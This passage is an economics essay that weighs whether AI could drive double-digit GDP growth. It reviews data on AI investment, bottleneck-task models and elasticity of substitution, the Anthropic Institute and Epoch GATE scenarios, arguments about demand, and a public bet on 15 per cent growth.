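The shares are approximate, because some of the spending is abroad and some has nothing to do with AI. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) counts only spending within the United States on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings, which reached 2.5 per cent of output in the third quarter of 2026, against an average of 1.3 per cent between 2009 and 2024. Spending on the buildings alone, without the servers inside, is also accelerating. *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace* (Downing, 2026) reported a rise of 73 per cent in a year. By October the annual pace was $105 billion, up 94 per cent, according to *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized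 $105.2 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The whole economy has hardly sped up. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in a year. Such a small change is expected, because spending worth 1.2 per cent of output adds at most 1.2 percentage points to growth if it doubles in a year, and less if much of the equipment is imported. Chip imports surged that quarter. Home building shrank at a rate of 3.3 per cent as data centres drew investment away from it, a mild version of the scramble that Binder expects.

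Some of the increase in spending also reflects higher prices. Klein describes tight supplies of memory and of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and finds that most of the extra money goes to the few companies that make the equipment. Physical capacity has therefore probably grown more slowly than spending.

Power equipment is another bottleneck. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) cites a survey in which large transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and the largest 144. A data centre takes about two years to build, so a company that ordered its transformer on the first day of construction would still wait almost six months for power after the building was finished.

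Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus at $8.2 billion, of which new power infrastructure is only about $0.4 billion, or 5 per cent. A shortage of power infrastructure can still keep the rest of the campus idle, much as damaged railways kept West German factories idle in 1946.

Firms have started to plan around these waits. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that developers are turning to technologies they once thought too unwieldy, but that local opposition and shortages of skilled workers still threaten even large projects.

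Shortages like these are hard to see in Binder's model. The official 71-industry tables group transformers with household appliances, so the model in effect lets a refrigerator factory make transformers. The tables also group chips with other electronics. A first doubling in four to five years therefore looks more like a good outcome than a central forecast. Full automation would, however, remove today's shortage of skilled workers.

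The boom is also small compared with what Binder's model requires. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that AI infrastructure will absorb an average of 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the American canal, railway, electrification, motorway or telecoms booms. In the model, the first doubling would need total investment of 30 to 50 per cent of output. Yet the five companies' investment is already on course to exceed the cash they earn from operations in 2026, so they are borrowing and leasing more. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, says AI is so far absorbing resources faster than it generates returns. Investors would have to be much surer of those returns to pay for an expansion ten times as large.

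### What companies' spending implies about growth

Wachter and Wachter work backwards from the spending to how productive AI must have become for it to pay. In their model, the amount of capital that AI companies want rises in proportion to AI's productivity. They estimate that the companies had $620 billion of capital before the boom and that a quarter of it wears out each year. If productivity is multiplied by *m*, spending over the four years from 2024 to 2027 has to cover the expansion as well as four years of wear:

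620 × (0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × *m*) = 2,452

The solution is *m* ≈ 2.7. AI made up about 3 per cent of the economy before the boom, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds about 5 per cent to GDP by 2030.

Wachter and Wachter then suppose a 50 per cent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and the same chance in 2030. This gives a one-in-four chance of no further jump and a gain of 5 per cent, a one-in-two chance of one jump and a gain of 20 per cent, and a one-in-four chance of two jumps and a gain of 58 per cent. They chose the 50 per cent probability to represent maximum uncertainty, so only the 5 per cent gain comes from the investment data.

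Even that estimate is shaky. Spending in 2027 makes up 44 per cent of the total in the calculation, and none of the five companies has issued a formal forecast for that year. The method also measures what managers believe, and they may be caught up in a bubble. Wachter and Wachter add that companies in a race may each build for a market that only one of them can win. The implied jump ranges from a factor of 2.0 at Amazon to 6.1 at Oracle.

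They compare their scenarios with East Asia, where income per person rose 8 to 13 times over 25 to 30 years. With two further jumps, AI's productivity would rise almost twentyfold in five years. But they point out that this gain is for one sector, while the East Asian figures are for whole economies. Even the 58 per cent scenario, added to ordinary growth, would average about 9 per cent a year from 2024 to 2030, with most of the gain arriving at the end.

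That is slower than Binder's first doubling, largely because the model assumes that AI makes one sector far more productive while the rest of the economy, including farms, hospitals and building sites, keeps growing at its usual pace.

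## Growth if some work still needs people

If AI could read every scan and write every report in a hospital, but only people could nurse the patients, the hospital could treat only as many patients as its nurses could look after. Nursing would be a bottleneck task, meaning that other tasks can't easily replace it and total output is limited when it doesn't expand. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) uses an exact definition from the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task does too, or when one more unit of it becomes ever more valuable.

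How tight a bottleneck is depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how much buyers switch between tasks when relative prices change. If σ is 0.5 and one task becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to another, people use only about 5 per cent more of it relative to the other, so they spend a smaller share of their money on it. If σ is zero, people use tasks in fixed proportions whatever their prices.

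### How far output can rise

Suppose people do two kinds of work, office work and hands-on work, and buyers spend the same amount on each. If σ is 0.5, then

output = 1 ÷ (0.25 ÷ office work + 0.25 ÷ hands-on work)

At first, half the workers do each kind of work, so each quantity is 0.5 and output is 1. Now suppose machines can do unlimited office work for free. The first fraction falls to zero, and output rises to 2. If the former office workers all move to hands-on work, its quantity doubles to 1 and output reaches 4. Output can't rise further until the workforce grows, people get better at hands-on work, or machines can do some of it too.

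More generally, if tasks with a share *h* of spending stay human and everything else becomes free, the most that output can be multiplied by is

limit = *h*^(1/(σ−1))

The formula applies whenever σ is below one. It also applies to an economy where machines already do some of the work, provided *h* is a share of wages and people add enough capital to keep its return unchanged.

| Share that stays human | Limit if σ = 0 | Limit if σ = 0.3 | Limit if σ = 0.5 | Annual growth if σ = 0.5 and the rise takes 10 years | The same over 20 years |
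|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2% | 1% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 7% | 4% |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 15% | 7% |
| 20% | 5 | 10 | 25 | 38% | 17% |
| 5% | 20 | 72 | 400 | 82% | 35% |

The formula limits how high output can rise, but growth on the way there depends on how fast firms automate. If they somehow achieved the fourfold rise in three years, output would grow by 59 per cent a year. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* makes the same point about a family of growth models. In these models, the task with the slowest productivity growth determines the long-run growth rate, but automating the other tasks can still cause a temporary explosion in growth.

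Under partial automation, a shortage of workers still limits the economy, as premise 3 says. But the limit comes at a higher level of output, and until the economy reaches it, growth could be faster than in any large economy so far.

### Whether freed workers can do what is left

The limits in the table assume that everyone displaced by machines moves into the remaining work. Binder makes the same assumption when he argues that a few human tasks would matter little. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The formula gives this result when σ is zero, the least favourable value, so Binder's estimate of the limit is cautious.

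He is less cautious about the workers. The next table shows how far output can rise when one task in 20 still needs people, depending on how many people move into that work.

| | Nobody moves | The number doing it doubles | Everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 72 |
| σ = 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 400 |

If σ is zero, the whole gain comes from people changing jobs. For the economy to double every year, the number of people doing the remaining tasks would also have to double every year. At that rate, both would be 20 times as large in just over four years.

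The United States moved people into defence work that fast between 1940 and 1943, but many of them were soldiers, whom the government could conscript. If the remaining tasks were surgery or electrical work, former accountants would take years to learn them. Binder also expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by the time the economy has grown 20-fold. That seems plausible, but he offers no evidence for it.

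### What past automation suggests

The size of the limit depends heavily on σ, and economists disagree about its value. Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report) and Tonetti use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They start from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which average 0.3 in one survey and range from 0.4 to 0.7 in recent papers. These estimates should overstate σ, because they include the effect of firms handing whole tasks over to machines.

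Computers provide more direct evidence. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a larger share of their money on computing as it got cheaper. These figures predate most of the AI boom, which could reverse the trend.

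If σ were one or more, there would be no limit. Bara works through the case where σ is one and physical work stays human. If thinking and physical work each receive half of spending, computing power grows by 22 per cent a year, and the number of workers and their productivity stay constant, output grows by about 10 per cent a year indefinitely.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, while machines and people kept improving at their actual rates, 87 per cent of the growth in TFP up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. But improving a machine helps less and less if it keeps doing the same few tasks, so most growth came from automating more tasks.

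By their estimates, machines have taken over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950. If machines take over a fraction *x* of the remaining tasks each year and do them for almost nothing, output per worker grows at a rate of *x* ÷ (1 − σ). With σ at 0.3, growth of 10 per cent a year would require *x* to be about 7 per cent, four times the past pace, and growth of 30 per cent would require about 18 per cent, eleven times the past pace.

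When Jones and Tonetti project the historical pattern forward, automation and research speed each other up, but growth still reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060, when the last human tasks are automated.

The weakest part of this work is the measure of which tasks machines had taken over by each year. Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call the measurement "heroic" and mark the paper as preliminary. Still, the slow acceleration follows mostly from the low value of σ, so a somewhat different history of automation probably wouldn't overturn that result.

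### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, applies the same kind of model to the next few years. It sets σ at 0.5 and divides American workers into two groups. Management, professional, sales and office jobs, which the paper calls cognitive, employ 62 per cent of workers. In the model, AI can do some of the tasks in these jobs but none of the tasks in other jobs, such as building and driving.

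A scenario consists mainly of guesses about how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much it lowers the tasks' cost. The model then calculates output, wages and unemployment.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
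| Share of human tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that needs no worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth (continuous rate) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extreme scenario's 15.4 per cent is equivalent to annual growth of 16.6 per cent. Korinek and colleagues don't attach probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, and the answers implied median growth of 5.3 per cent in 2030, close to the substantial scenario.

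The formula implies that machines doing 30 per cent of human tasks at no cost could at most double output. In the extreme scenario, GDP is only 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI, because AI still costs money, new capital arrives slowly and many displaced workers are still looking for jobs. The gain would be 43 per cent if investors supplied unlimited capital at the usual return, and 21 per cent if they were much more reluctant to invest.

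The slow movement of workers is also relevant to Binder's argument. In American data for 2010–19, only 19 per cent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job moved into non-cognitive work. The extreme scenario assumes that switching becomes even harder when so many people try it at once, and unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 18 per cent.

In the extreme scenario, the economy spends about a third more on research in 2030 than it would have without AI, but its stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger, because new ideas take decades to accumulate and physical tasks still slow research down. Korinek and colleagues call this effect a likely lower bound, because in their model better research doesn't lead to better AI. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that more than one outside reviewer thought the effect on technological progress might be too small,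 while some thought the extreme scenario was really a thought experiment.

The model also leaves out robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. Even without robots, its assumptions allow a lot of growth after that. If AI eventually did all cognitive work at no cost, the other 38 per cent of work would limit output to about seven times its starting level, which equals growth of 22 per cent a year over ten years or 10 per cent a year over twenty. With σ at zero, the limit would be only 2.7 times. Binder's figure of one task in 20 therefore depends on robots that work well.

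### Why another model gives faster growth

GATE, a model built by Epoch AI, produces much faster growth than the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario from the same amount of automation. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that world output in GATE can grow by more than 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of economically useful tasks. For growth to reach 30 per cent a year, AI must be able to do 50 to 70 per cent of them. In the Anthropic Institute's scenario, AI can affect 30 per cent of tasks, but American output grows by only about 5.5 per cent a year.

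The elasticity explains little of this gap. GATE uses a σ of about 0.6, which raises the limit at 30 per cent automation only from 2.0 times to 2.4 times.

Adoption matters more. In GATE, firms start using AI for a task as soon as it can do it, whereas people in the substantial scenario use AI for only 40 per cent of the tasks it could affect. The cost of AI work matters too. AI lowers the cost of a task by 36 per cent in the substantial scenario, while in GATE investors build so many chips that AI workers soon become abundant.

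That requires very high spending. GATE calculates that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output and more than 60 times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested that year. Potlogea and Ho think this is some evidence that the world is investing too little, but accept that investors may know something the model leaves out. They also consider the model's default forecast of 23 per cent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

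The modellers tried to slow growth by adding uncertainty for investors, letting AI developers capture only part of the value they create, and preventing workers from switching tasks. Growth was still 12 per cent a year when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks. But they didn't add slow adoption or the difficulty of building robots, which sceptics consider two of the main obstacles. They also left out growth in total factor productivity, which would have made output grow faster.

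GATE is good evidence that bottleneck tasks alone needn't prevent a few years of very fast growth. It is a poor guide to when that growth would come, and the Anthropic Institute's scenarios are more useful for the next few years. In both models, growth lasts only while automation continues. If AI stopped after automating 30 per cent of tasks, output in GATE could reach at most 2.4 times its starting level, which would allow growth of 20 per cent a year for only about five years.

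### Five conditions for double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but doubt that GDP will do the same. They consider growth above 10 per cent a year in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, about twice the usual pace.

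They recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 per cent a year, and one that becomes ten times as large in that time grows by 16.6 per cent a year. They think most people would find the doubling impressive and the tenfold rise absurd. The exercise is useful, but intuition about levels can also be wrong. China's output per person rose ninefold between 1982 and 2007, which few people would have believed beforehand.

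Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five things at once: fast automation across the economy, continued high spending on whatever machines produce, buyers and investors for the extra output, no costly AI-driven cyberattacks, and explosive technological progress from automated research. If all five were necessary, such growth would be improbable even if each were fairly likely, but some look more necessary than others.

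Rapid automation is the hardest requirement to do without. Ten years of 10 per cent growth would multiply output by 2.6. With σ at 0.5, machines would have to take over at least 38 per cent of human tasks in that time, even if they worked at no cost. That is well short of the whole economy, but far faster than past automation. Binder replies that a few years of slow adoption hardly matter when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is a fair answer if the question is whether rapid growth will ever happen, but Moll and Imas are making a claim about the next 15 years.

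The share of spending that goes to machine-made output could fall because people prefer human work in some jobs, such as childcare, or because land and other physical inputs stay scarce. With σ at 0.5, if machines cut the price of half of all tasks by a factor of 16 relative to the rest, those tasks' share of spending would fall from a half to a fifth, which would slow GDP growth in the way Trammell describes. This is largely the same bottleneck effect, measured through spending, so it shouldn't count as an obstacle separate from slow automation.

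Binder accepts that human services will become relatively expensive, but he points out that people still lack many goods. He estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so worldwide demand for goods is unlikely to run out for a long time. This argument is weaker for the United States, where people already spend much of their money on services.

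Cyberattacks seem less of a threat to growth over a decade. An attack that destroys some output lowers growth that year, but growth rebounds if firms can repair the damage. To keep annual growth at 10 per cent instead of 15 per cent, attackers would have to permanently destroy a further 4 per cent of output every year. Attacks might do more harm by making firms afraid to use AI.

Very fast growth may require fast progress in AI research, even if it doesn't require explosive progress in every other field. Growth in the extreme scenario reaches 15 per cent with almost no help from new ideas, and Binder's calculation assumes none. But the extreme scenario also assumes that AI itself improves very quickly, which Anthropic says would probably require AI that can improve itself.

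### Who would buy the output

If machines took most jobs, the people who lost their wages might be unable to afford what the machines made. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued in *The Lights in the Tunnel* that a mass-market economy must eventually decline under heavy automation because workers and customers are the same people.

Ford is right that workers might have no extra money to spend. In the extreme scenario, total pay in 2030 is only 0.5 per cent higher than without AI, while income from capital is 81 per cent higher. Almost all the additional output therefore belongs to the owners of capital. They have enough income to buy it, but they might choose not to.

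An economy can grow without ordinary households buying more, as the United States did during the Second World War, when the government bought most of the extra output. In an AI boom, the owners of machines could take the government's place by ordering more machines, power stations and factories. That could go on for years, but firms would stop investing if they no longer expected anyone to buy what the new factories would eventually make.

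A government could also tax capital and give the money to people who had lost work. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI and leave everyone else more than 20 per cent better off. They add that no country has made transfers on that scale in response to new technology. Their model leaves out the possibility that layoffs reduce spending and thereby cause more layoffs, so it may overstate growth in the extreme scenario.

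Weak demand could therefore cause one or more recessions during a boom. But it doesn't cap growth the way a shortage of nurses does, because governments and central banks can raise spending without waiting for anyone to invent or build anything. It is much harder to say whether they would do so in time.

### A bet on 15 per cent

Moll has bet money on his view, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He and Andrew Ho (not the Anson Ho who wrote about GATE) will pay $240,000 if American output per person grows by at least 15 per cent within a year by the end of 2033. If it doesn't, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen will pay them $60,000. At these four-to-one odds, Moll and Ho expect to gain only if they think the chance of such growth is below 20 per cent, and the other three only if they think it is higher.

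The bettors will use official figures for real GDP per person and compare each quarter with the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession won't count. Only humans will count as people, even if statisticians later include AI systems in the population. All payments will rise with inflation.

The extreme scenario's growth in 2030 would be just enough for MacAskill's side to win. They need only one year of such growth, so they could also win if a short burst of automation soon ran into bottleneck tasks. But if output per person grew by 12 per cent every year until 2033, Moll would win the bet even though he had been wrong about double-digit growth.
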